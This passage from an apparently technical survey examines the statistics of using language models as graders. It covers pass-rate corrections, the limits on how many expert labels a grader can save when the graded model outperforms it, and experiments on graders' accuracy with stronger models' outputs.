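The changes are the new model's rates minus the old model's, θ is the new model's true accuracy, and J is the old model's value. In the running example, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.70, or the four points in the table. At a true accuracy of 90%, a change in sensitivity has nine times the effect of an equal change in specificity. Dividing by J magnifies both effects, and they would be twice as large if J were 0.35.

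The formula also implies that reusing the error rates can give the wrong accuracy even when J is the same on both models. For example, if sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70, J stays at 0.70, but both changes raise the pass rate. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the corrected accuracy is then 14 points too high. A stronger model seems likely to shift the two rates in these directions.

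If two models' pass rates are corrected with the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. The correction can widen the gap but can't reverse it, so if the raw pass rates put the wrong model ahead, the correction puts it further ahead.

Fiedler first simulated comparisons in which the second model was five points more accurate and the grader's sensitivity and specificity were equal to each other. In one series, J was 0.05 higher on the second model than on the first. Even at moderate levels of J, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time, and coverage fell further as J decreased. In the other series, J was 0.3 on the first model and increasingly higher on the second. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction did worse than no correction. Correcting each model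 with its own error rates removed much of the bias but left wide intervals, while PPI++ with each model's own labels kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

The second test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The graded models were Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and the graders were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each grader read the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The labels came from a random third of the questions. Fiedler treated Qwen as the established model, which already had labels, and Gemma 3 as a new model with none.

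The table gives the results for Mistral Large. Differences are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models.

| Subject | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True difference | Raw pass rates | Corrected with Qwen's rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
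| Math | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by almost five points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so a developer would have been confident that Gemma 3 was worse. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the corrected difference was −0.218, and its interval was also well below zero. In all eight combinations of subject and grader, the estimate corrected with Qwen's rates was further from the truth than the estimate from raw pass rates.

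Mistral Large's sensitivity on biology answers differed more between Qwen and Gemma 3 than its specificity did. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler highlights its low specificity on Gemma 3's answers, 0.35, but it was nearly as low on Qwen's, at 0.40. Putting these figures into the formula gives an error of about −0.46, which would lower Gemma 3's true accuracy of 0.77 to an estimate of 0.31. The actual estimate was 0.24.

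Both graders passed the same share of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, 74.6%, which suggests that the cause lies in the answers themselves. Perhaps some of Gemma 3's reasoning no longer pointed to any option once the letter was removed. If so, the experiment's design accounts for part of the error. The result would still violate the condition, because a trait of one model's writing would be changing verdicts without changing whether the answer is right.

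In the other subjects, the failures were milder or harder to see. In math, the difference in J between the two models could be due to chance, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. The raw difference between the models was almost exactly right because both pass rates were too high by about 39 points, and the errors canceled.

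PPI++ did better than the shared correction in most of these comparisons, but it was not reliable in all of them. In biology, it identified the better model but overstated the lead, and its interval of 0.059 to 0.237 just missed the true value. Fiedler recommends PPI++ when J is at least moderate on both models, and advises weaker claims when J is low. Fiedler also notes that developers need labeled outputs from each model to check whether sharing error rates is justified, which removes some of the hoped-for saving.

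Fiedler chose the two models because they performed similarly. The experiment shows that the condition can fail badly even between models of nearly equal accuracy, but it doesn't test how error rates change as models become much stronger.

### Carrying a correction to another subject

Similarly, when a grader states probabilities, developers can fit a curve that makes them more accurate, and may want to reuse that curve elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab (2026) audited this practice in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, using 13 graders and eight kinds of task, including school arithmetic, summarization and programming. They ran 1,176 tests, each time fitting a curve on one task and trying it on another.

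A transfer counted as harmful if the adjusted probabilities had a larger squared error than the grader's original ones. In the main set of 448 transfers, a two-parameter curve (Platt scaling) fitted to another task was harmful 34% of the time. A one-parameter adjustment (temperature scaling) fitted to 16 labels from the new task was harmful 9% of the time.

That comparison changes the method as well as the source of the labels. With the method held fixed, local labels reduced the harm rate from 34% to 12% for the two-parameter curve, but only from 13% to 9% for the one-parameter adjustment. Apparently the simpler one-parameter adjustment carried over fairly well, while the more flexible curve picked up peculiarities of the task on which Afrin and Shihab had fitted it.

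They also tested the shortcut of trusting a borrowed curve if the graded model is about as accurate on the new task as on the old. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks correlated only weakly with how much the two-parameter curve helped or hurt (r = 0.25, with an interval that included zero). When they repeated the experiment with answers from a second model, the correlation fell to 0.09.

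A grader's probabilities can be badly wrong on a new task even if the share of correct outputs is the same as on the old one. Suppose a grader gives half of the outputs a 75% chance of being correct and the other half 25%, and both figures are accurate on the old task. On the new task they might be reversed, so that outputs rated at 75% are right only a quarter of the time and outputs rated at 25% are right three quarters of the time. Half of the outputs are correct on both tasks. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method that uses only unlabelled outputs from the new task can rule out such a reversal.

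Borrowed corrections may do more harm to better graders. The borrowed two-parameter curve did harm 55% of the time for four newer graders of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose original probabilities were more accurate. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average, while the same kind of curve fitted to 16 local labels improved them. Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because only one grader was a frontier model.

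The audit mainly tests changes of domain. It used answers from two small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, fitting each curve to a model's answers on one task and testing it on the same model's answers on another. The second model was there to repeat the experiment, so the audit never tested a curve fitted to one model's answers on the other's.

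## The mathematical limit when the graded model is better than the grader

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that a grader can at most halve the number of expert labels needed when the graded model is right more often than the grader's verdicts are. It also showed that such a grader can rank better models below worse ones.

### How a better model can get a lower score

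Dorner and colleagues give each output two scores of 0 or 1, a true one and the grader's. The true score might record whether an answer matches the key, whether people preferred it to a rival's, or whether it is safe. The grader's bias on a model is its pass rate minus the model's average true score, θ:

bias = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity)

The first term is the share of outputs that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are correct but fail. The bias can affect the models' order because it depends on θ, sensitivity and specificity, which can all change from model to model. If the bias were the same for every model, the order would stay the same.

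In a hypothetical test of 100 yes/no questions, a grader marks each answer by comparing it with its own. The grader gets 80 questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, while model B gets those 80 and 10 more right. A matches the grader on the 80 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. A therefore scores 95. B matches on 80 plus 10 and scores 90, even though it gets more questions right than A.

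| | True score | Score from the grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 | 94% | 0% | 80% |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 89% | 0% | 80% |
| A perfect model | 100 | 80 | 80% | none to fail | 80% |

A model loses a point for each further question it gets right. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when the models get right every question that the grader gets right. Real models don't meet that condition exactly, but the paper cites earlier research which found that when one classifier is more accurate than another on real data, it usually gets right the cases that the other gets right.

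With more than two options, the model and the grader can be wrong in different ways, which weakens the effect, but it can still reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge with four options per question. They corrected some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to create two hypothetical models, one with accuracy improved by 5% and the other by 10%. The grader was GPT-4, which has 84% accuracy on MMLU. Judged by GPT-4's answers, the three models ranked in reverse order of their true accuracy, and GPT-4 itself ranked first.

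A test with only real models gave a milder result. Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, graded the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. Its answers scrambled their order but did not fully reverse it. All of these models are now long out of date.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested language models as graders of search results, including results from rankers that were themselves built on language models. Human judgments placed some artificial "oracle" rankers above all the rankers built on language models. The graders completely reversed that order. The cause may be different, but here too the graders gave higher scores to systems that resembled them.

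### Why high agreement doesn't guarantee the right order

In the yes/no example, agreement is 80% for every model, so a developer could not detect the reversal by checking agreement. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with agreement r can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by as much as 1 − r. Suppose r is 95% and a model is right 90% of the time. The model's measured accuracy would be 95% if all the grader's mistakes were passing wrong outputs, and 85% if they were all failing correct ones.

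Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten points here. At the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported, the gap would have to exceed 30 points. Leading models often differ by two or three points, so agreement would need to be around 99% or higher on each model to guarantee their order.

That is the worst case, but low agreement can also be harmless. Dorner and colleagues also built a grader that gave the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly. Its mistakes did not depend on which model it was grading, so they shrank the gaps between models without changing their order.

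Only experiments can show how often real graders behave this well. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which grader scores determine the true ranking of models without any expert labels. Its analysis supports the common belief that graders rank models more reliably with two-level scores, such as pass and fail, than with longer scales. In its experiments, rankings based on grader scores alone held up on many datasets but not all.

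### The factor-two limit

Methods such as prediction-powered inference can remove the bias by using expert labels on the new model's outputs. The grader's verdicts then make the estimate more precise. Dorner and colleagues measure this gain as the factor by which the verdicts multiply the effective number of expert labels. With a factor of 2, for example, 100 labels and the grader are as informative as 200 labels alone.

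The factor depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true scores:

factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of the variation in true scores that the verdicts account for. Grading more outputs reduces the uncertainty from that share, but only expert labels can reduce the rest. If ρ² is 0.5, half of the variation remains, so even with unlimited verdicts, the same precision still requires half as many labels as it would without the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it has only a random sample of labels and treats the grader as a black box.

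For pass/fail verdicts, the squared correlation works out as

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the grader's pass rate and J is Youden's J. The table applies this to the three cases from the running example.

| | Original model | Stronger model, specificity 0.80 | Stronger model, specificity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
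| ρ² | 0.495 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| Largest possible factor | 1.98 | 1.45 | 1.14 |

The grader has the same error rates in the middle column as in the first, and its agreement is higher. But it is much less useful, because nearly all of the stronger model's outputs are correct, so a failing verdict is often a mistake.

The main theorem is that if agreement is at least one half and no higher than θ, then ρ² is at most one half. It follows that the factor is at most 2.

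The best case the theorem allows shows why. Suppose that, on 100 outputs, the model and the grader each make ten mistakes. The most useful grader with that error rate fails all ten wrong outputs and ten correct ones. Half of the outputs it fails are correct, so experts still have to check them. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. A step in one of the proofs implies that the exact limit is 2θ, so the factor can approach 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

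A grader can contribute even less when the graded model knows everything the grader knows. On yes/no questions, the factor for such models is at most 1.125, and for model B in the earlier example it is about 1.01.

There is no matching lower limit. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that passed 90% of its outputs at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time, and the pass rate would equal the model's true accuracy. The grader's verdicts would still save no labels, because confirming that the bias was zero would take as many labels as measuring θ directly. J is a better guide than agreement because ρ² can't exceed the absolute value of J. A grader with a J of 0.40 therefore can't have a factor above 1.67 on any model.

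### The experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for real graders and models, all from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, the graders were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, when the graded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 70B. It exceeded 2 only when the leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

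On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded six models, and a majority vote of experts supplied the true scores. The factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. The theorem can't explain all of these results, because a model's true score here is the share of comparisons it wins, which averages about 50%, well below GPT-4's agreement with the experts. The formula for ρ² does explain them, since it gives a factor of about 2 when θ is 0.50 and agreement is 85% (first column of the table). A grader with that level of agreement saves at most about half of the labels, whether or not the graded model is better than the grader.

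When the grader, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a probability instead of a verdict, the factor rose for every model. It was still under 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the grader, but slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the grader.

In the MMLU tests, the grader answered each question itself and passed any model that gave the same answer. This design made judging and answering the same task, so the tests don't show how hard one is compared with the other. A grader that read a model's reasoning might do better or worse.

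### When checking is easier than solving

The theorem applies when agreement is no higher than θ. Dorner and colleagues chose this condition for tasks where judging is about as hard as doing, and they expect larger savings where judging is much easier. If the grader makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. For a grader that makes half as many mistakes, the limit is 4.

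Large savings in expert labels still require a very accurate grader. By the tighter version of the limit, cutting labels tenfold for a model that is right 90% of the time requires at least 98.2% agreement. Even that may not be enough, because the limit is a best case. A grader with 95% agreement on the same model cuts labels by a factor of just 1.9 if it passes every correct output and half of the wrong ones.

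The most straightforward way to make judging easier is to give the grader a reference answer. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that the grader can then compare a solution with the reference answer without having to find its own solution. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) supports this with 800 hand-checked responses from four frontier models of the time. Even the small Qwen3-4B graded at close to human level when it had the reference answer. The paper also cites a study of business and finance questions in which small models with a reference answer graded better than larger models without one.

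Experts still have to write the answer key, but they write it once per question and can reuse it for every later model. This takes much less work than labelling each model's outputs. A key works only where checking a short answer is enough to grade the response, which excludes proofs, essays and most advice.

Giving the grader tools could also help. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes graders that only read an output and its supplied context from those that reach a verdict through explicit checks. The second kind might run a program to see whether it works. The theorem uses only a grader's verdicts, so it covers these graders too, and tools avoid the limit only if they raise agreement above θ. That is harder if the graded model has already used the same tools to fix its mistakes.

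Some work is easier to check than to produce, as *Hard2Verify* found when models checked their own mathematics. We can also use its published scores to estimate how many labels a grader would save. Experts marked 1,860 steps written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models of 2025, and found 58% correct. *Hard2Verify* reports two different averages of each grader's sensitivity (the share of correct steps it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong steps it catches), and we can calculate both rates from them. For GPT-5, one rate was about 94% and the other 79%, which would cut the number of labels needed by a factor of a little above 2. Checking was therefore easier than solving for GPT-5, but Llama 3.3 70B was close to useless as a grader on the same steps. It passed about 98% of correct steps but caught only 10% of wrong ones, so its factor was about 1.04.

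The theorem's limit did not apply to GPT-5, partly because so many of the steps were wrong. If a later model got 95% of its steps right and GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, GPT-5's agreement would be below 95% and its factor would fall to between 1.2 and 1.4. GPT-5 had also written some of the steps it graded, and it was as capable as the other two models, so the result is weak evidence about graders less capable than the model they grade.

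### Choosing which outputs experts label

The proof also assumes that the developer picks the outputs to label at random. In a later revision, Dorner and colleagues state this explicitly and limit their claim to "non-adaptive" evaluation, in which earlier labels don't influence the choice of later ones.

One alternative is to divide the questions by subject and sample from each, since a grader that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor separately for MMLU's 57 subjects and found little benefit from this. The factor stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 graded stronger models, and exceeded 2 in six subjects when the stronger Claude Sonnet graded GPT-4.

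Another approach is to label the outputs that are likely to be most informative. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to guide the choice and reduces mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that random sampling was sometimes about as good in a setting where the evaluator can stop at any time and still have a valid interval.

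*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) reports the largest gain, using a method with no grader. The method learns from earlier models' results which questions call for similar abilities, then predicts the new model's chance of success on each question. It is more likely to select questions where the outcome is uncertain or would reveal most about the model, and it updates its predictions after every answer. It needed up to five times fewer questions than random sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. If an expert has to mark each answer, the number of labels needed falls by the same factor.

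This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method chooses its questions and has information that the theorem leaves out. But that information comes from older models, and Wu and colleagues note that their starting estimate of a new model's abilities may be inaccurate as models evolve. With enough questions, the interval remains valid even if the predictions are poor, because the method corrects them with the new model's actual results. Poor predictions do widen the interval, so a model unlike its predecessors would need more labels.

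## Experiments that test graders on stronger models' outputs

A developer has to know how accurate a grader is on the new model's outputs to correct a pass rate or predict how many labels the grader will save. Developers can't calculate this accuracy from a formula, but researchers have measured it for some graders. In the cleanest experiments, a grader judged weaker and stronger models' answers to questions that had an answer key, so researchers could check its judgments without asking experts.

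### Graders trained on weaker models' answers

Singh and colleagues trained graders on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Most of the questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weaker models got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice benchmark that Fiedler also used, the weaker models scored 34% to 43% and the stronger ones 56% to 69%.

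Each model answered every question 20 times. Singh and colleagues then paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same model to the same question, and the grader had to pick the correct one. The grader got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders. A grader that always chose the first answer would therefore score zero, and one that chose at random would score 25%.

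Three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) were trained as graders with three methods, using example verdicts written by GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the grader learns to imitate correct verdicts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favor a correct verdict over an incorrect one on the same pair of answers. The third method combines SFT and DPO. No grader marked answers from the model it was built on.

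Let W be a grader trained on weak models' answers, and let S be a grader built from the same model and recipe but trained on strong models' answers. Acc is the share of pairs a grader judges correctly, and the subscript shows which models wrote the answers.

| Measure | Formula | A negative value means |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Acc_strong(W) − Acc_weak(W) | The old grader does worse on new models |
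| Refresh advantage | Acc_strong(S) − Acc_strong(W) | Retraining makes grading of new models worse |
| Backward compatibility | Acc_weak(S) − Acc_weak(W) | The new grader is worse than the old one on old models |
| Compatibility shift | Acc_weak(S) − Acc_strong(S) | The new grader does worse on old models than on new ones |

The results below are in percentage points and cover only questions the graders had not seen in training. Singh and colleagues did not build a Llama grader for MMLU-Pro.

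| Grader | DeepScaleR: future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | MMLU-Pro: future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | | | |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
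| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −1.0 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −1.1 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.8 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −0.7 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −1.0 | +4.4 | +1.4 |

All fifteen graders trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, with the largest drop from 71.4% to 65.2%. Retraining on stronger models' answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 points, though graders retrained with SFT alone improved little. The retrained graders remained usable on weaker models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the original graders.

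Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Each accuracy figure comes from about 2,500 pairs, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points if the two sets of pairs are treated as independent. Seven of the nine drops on DeepScaleR are at least twice the standard error. None of the six drops on MMLU-Pro is that large, although all six differences are in the same direction.

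### Harder answers or outdated training

The graders may have scored lower on strong answers because their training was out of date, or just because strong models' answers are harder to grade. Singh and colleagues also tested the three models before training them as graders, which helps separate these explanations. On DeepScaleR, the untrained graders scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, with an average drop of 3.5 points. The nine trained graders had an average drop of 3.6 points. The comparison is rough, since the untrained graders scored only 31% to 41% even on weak answers, but it suggests that most of the drop would have happened even without outdated training.

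The graders retrained on strong answers give better evidence that training matters. On DeepScaleR, eight of the nine were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, all six were more accurate on strong answers. Retraining had reversed which answers were harder to grade. So these graders did have something like a calibrated range, in that they were more accurate on the kind of answers they had been trained on.

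Singh and colleagues also took the DPO graders trained on weak answers and gave them a further, shorter round of training on strong ones, which takes less compute than starting again. The accuracy gap between weak and strong answers narrowed for all three graders, from 5.5 points to 2.9 for Llama, from 1.6 to 0.4 for Ministral and from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral. But only Llama improved on both kinds of answer. Ministral's accuracy on strong answers stayed at about 55%, and its gap narrowed because it got worse on weak ones. Mistral gained 0.7 points on strong answers and lost 1.7 on weak ones.

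For Ministral and Mistral, the paper reports that graders trained from scratch on strong answers were still 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate on those answers, which doesn't support its description of their advantage as largely gone. The gap may remain partly because the extra round was only about a third as long as a full training run.

New questions were at least as much of a problem as new models. The nine DeepScaleR graders trained on weak answers were also tested on weak answers they had not seen. They scored 4.6 points lower on average when the questions were new than when the questions came from their training set. A developer who moves to a harder benchmark to test a stronger model changes the questions and the model at the same time.

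### What the paired design isolates

Exactly half of the answers in every test set were correct, so the drop can't come from a change in the share of correct answers, which changed agreement and kappa in the earlier worked example. The weak and strong sets also covered the same questions. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a grader couldn't score well by recognizing the better model's style.

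Singh and colleagues mostly matched weak models with newer ones from the same developer, such as Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 and Qwen 2 with Qwen 2.5, so a difference in developer is unlikely to explain the drop. But newer versions may also write longer or shorter answers or lay out their work differently, and the design doesn't separate the effect of strength from these or any other changes between versions.

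The pairs also came only from questions that the model answered inconsistently, because there was no pair to make if all 20 of its attempts were right or all 20 were wrong. This left between 36% and 65% of the DeepScaleR questions, depending on the model. An everyday grading job includes many easier answers.

The labels came from an answer key, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning counted as correct, though experts grading the reasoning might have disagreed. The graders were small, and even the "strong" models got at most half of the mathematics attempts right, far below what leading models now achieve.

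### Graders that mark one answer at a time

Many graders are general-purpose models prompted to grade without special training. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as graders, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, and had each one mark answers from all 15 on about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each grader passed or failed one answer at a time, so the experiment measured sensitivity and specificity separately. To compare the models' errors fairly, Zhou and colleagues calculated specificity only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once.

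In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly every grader showed a similar decline in all three subjects. The decline persisted when Zhou and colleagues used a much larger grader (Qwen3-235B), graders that reason at length before giving a verdict, and differently worded prompts.

A change that large would make a correction based on the old error rates very inaccurate. If this grader passed every correct answer from both models and the stronger model was right 60% of the time, the stronger model's raw pass rate would be about 93%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the specificity measured on the weaker model, would lower that only to about 90%.

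Singh and colleagues' drops of a few points look small by comparison. One likely reason is that their graders chose between two answers. A grader that overrates strong models' reasoning will pass wrong answers when it judges each answer on its own, but it can still choose correctly between two answers if it rates the right one slightly higher.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a similar contrast in a different task. Graders saw only correct solutions, and the study used their verdicts to predict how well a model would do on harder questions. For each half-year, it used the previous half-year's models to estimate how verdicts related to ability, then applied that relationship to new models. When graders scored each solution separately, the prediction error grew as new models moved further ahead of the best earlier one, but it did not grow when graders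 compared solutions in pairs.

That is the best evidence that a grader can extrapolate, but the method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) appeared. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability the graders underestimated. Hiding the long working roughly halved the error, though this could be due to chance. A new way of solving problems may reduce a grader's accuracy more than steady improvement does. But the reasoning models were also much better at mathematics, so the two causes are hard to separate. Since every solution was correct, the study doesn't show whether these graders would have caught mistakes.

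### Whether a grader has to be able to solve the question

A developer might try to predict a grader's accuracy from how well the grader answers the questions itself. JudgeBench (Tan et al., 2024) is a common test of graders on difficult material. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes it as 620 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, scored by objective correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that taking the correct and wrong answers from verifiable sources makes it harder for a grader to rely on style.

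*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and leading reward models (models trained to score answers) reached only about 64% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. Later graders' scores vary widely. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) reports 61.5% to 86.8% for a strong hosted model across a group of benchmarks that included JudgeBench. A grader that measured only text similarity scored 47.5% on JudgeBench itself, no better than guessing. The answers in JudgeBench come from models of 2024 or earlier, so even a perfect score would show only that a grader can judge answers from those older models.

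Tan and colleagues found that models better at solving a set of problems were also better at judging pairs of answers to them. Zhou and colleagues found the same relationship overall, but it changed with question difficulty. They scored graders by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a grader that does no better than chance.

On medium questions, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time, grading accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics questions, grading accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, equivalent to a J of 0.30. In one band of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they graded equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their grading accuracy differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem evidently may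 still miss errors in another solution to it.

A grader that cannot solve a question can do worse than chance. Suppose a grader marks three-option questions by comparing each answer with its own, which is always wrong. It then fails every correct answer and passes half of the wrong ones, if those are spread evenly over the two wrong options. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 0.5, so its J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason graders scored below chance on hard logical reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

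*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) scored models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, using each grader's own answers as the answer key. Every grader overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, as Dorner and colleagues' yes/no example predicts.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) compared how well each grader graded answers to questions it had itself answered correctly and to questions it had got wrong. In all cases, the graders did significantly better on the questions they had answered correctly. The paper raises the objection that the two groups may differ in other ways. Questions that a grader can answer may be easier to grade, whatever the grader knows.

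Giving the grader a reference answer reduces its dependence on its own ability but may not remove that dependence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and asked graders to mark by the replacements. The graders often marked by their own answers instead. When the replacement matched the grader's own answer, marking was almost as accurate as with the original reference. A grader could presumably also disregard a correct reference on a question it gets wrong, which is where a developer most needs the reference.

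### Whether the results carry over to frontier graders

Stronger models' errors are probably harder to catch even when frontier models are the graders, since Singh and colleagues found this with untrained graders and Zhou and colleagues found it with prompted ones, including GPT-4o. The size of the effect is much less certain for the best graders of 2026, because experiments with recent graders tend to compare models of similar strength, use planted errors, or lack an answer key.

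A grader's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), GPT, Grok and Gemini models checked one another's answers for false claims picked up from altered source material. GPT was right 94% of the time when it flagged its own answers, but only 78% of the time when it flagged Grok's. Across all three graders, 176 of the 209 apparent false alarms involved answers in which the model pointed out a conflict or declined to respond. A new model could adopt these habits without being any more capable.

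*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) changed only the model that wrote the flawed answers, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the questions, correct answers and types of error the same. The graders' ranking stayed mostly the same, but their accuracy figures changed. A developer could therefore still use an old validation to choose between graders, but would have less reason to trust its accuracy figures. The one exception to the ranking was for omissions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most capable grader overall, came last and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. That order is uncertain because there were only 50 answers for each type of flaw.

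*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used GPT-5.4-mini as its grader and compared its marks with one expert's. The grader passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on human-written solutions but failed it on solutions from language models. Its correlation with the expert on whether the result was correct was 0.76 for the human-written solutions and 0.62 for the models' solutions. Part of that drop may be because the models' solutions varied less in quality.

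The same difficulty affects *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether graders contradict themselves, for example by changing their preference when two answers swap places. Graders contradicted themselves about three times as often when all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash as when they came from six models of very different ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the harder cases. But answers from a single model are similar in quality, and six equally weak answers might have caused just as many contradictions. Human researchers also took 42% longer to compare the similar answers.

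Singh and colleagues also found that retraining helps, but there is no exact equivalent for a grader that works from a prompt. The closest option is to switch to a newer or larger model, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the graded models got stronger. In logical reasoning, both graders caught fewer than half of the strongest model's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o did.

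More recent comparisons are no more reassuring. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that two larger Anthropic models agreed less with Chatbot Arena votes than cheap graders did, although people vote for the answers they like, which may not be the correct ones. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, to re-mark 120 labelled runs of AI agents. It graded better than the weaker grader when its prompt left out the policy document that the agents were supposed to follow. With the document included, it became too strict, and one of its scores against the labels fell from 0.736 to 0.580.

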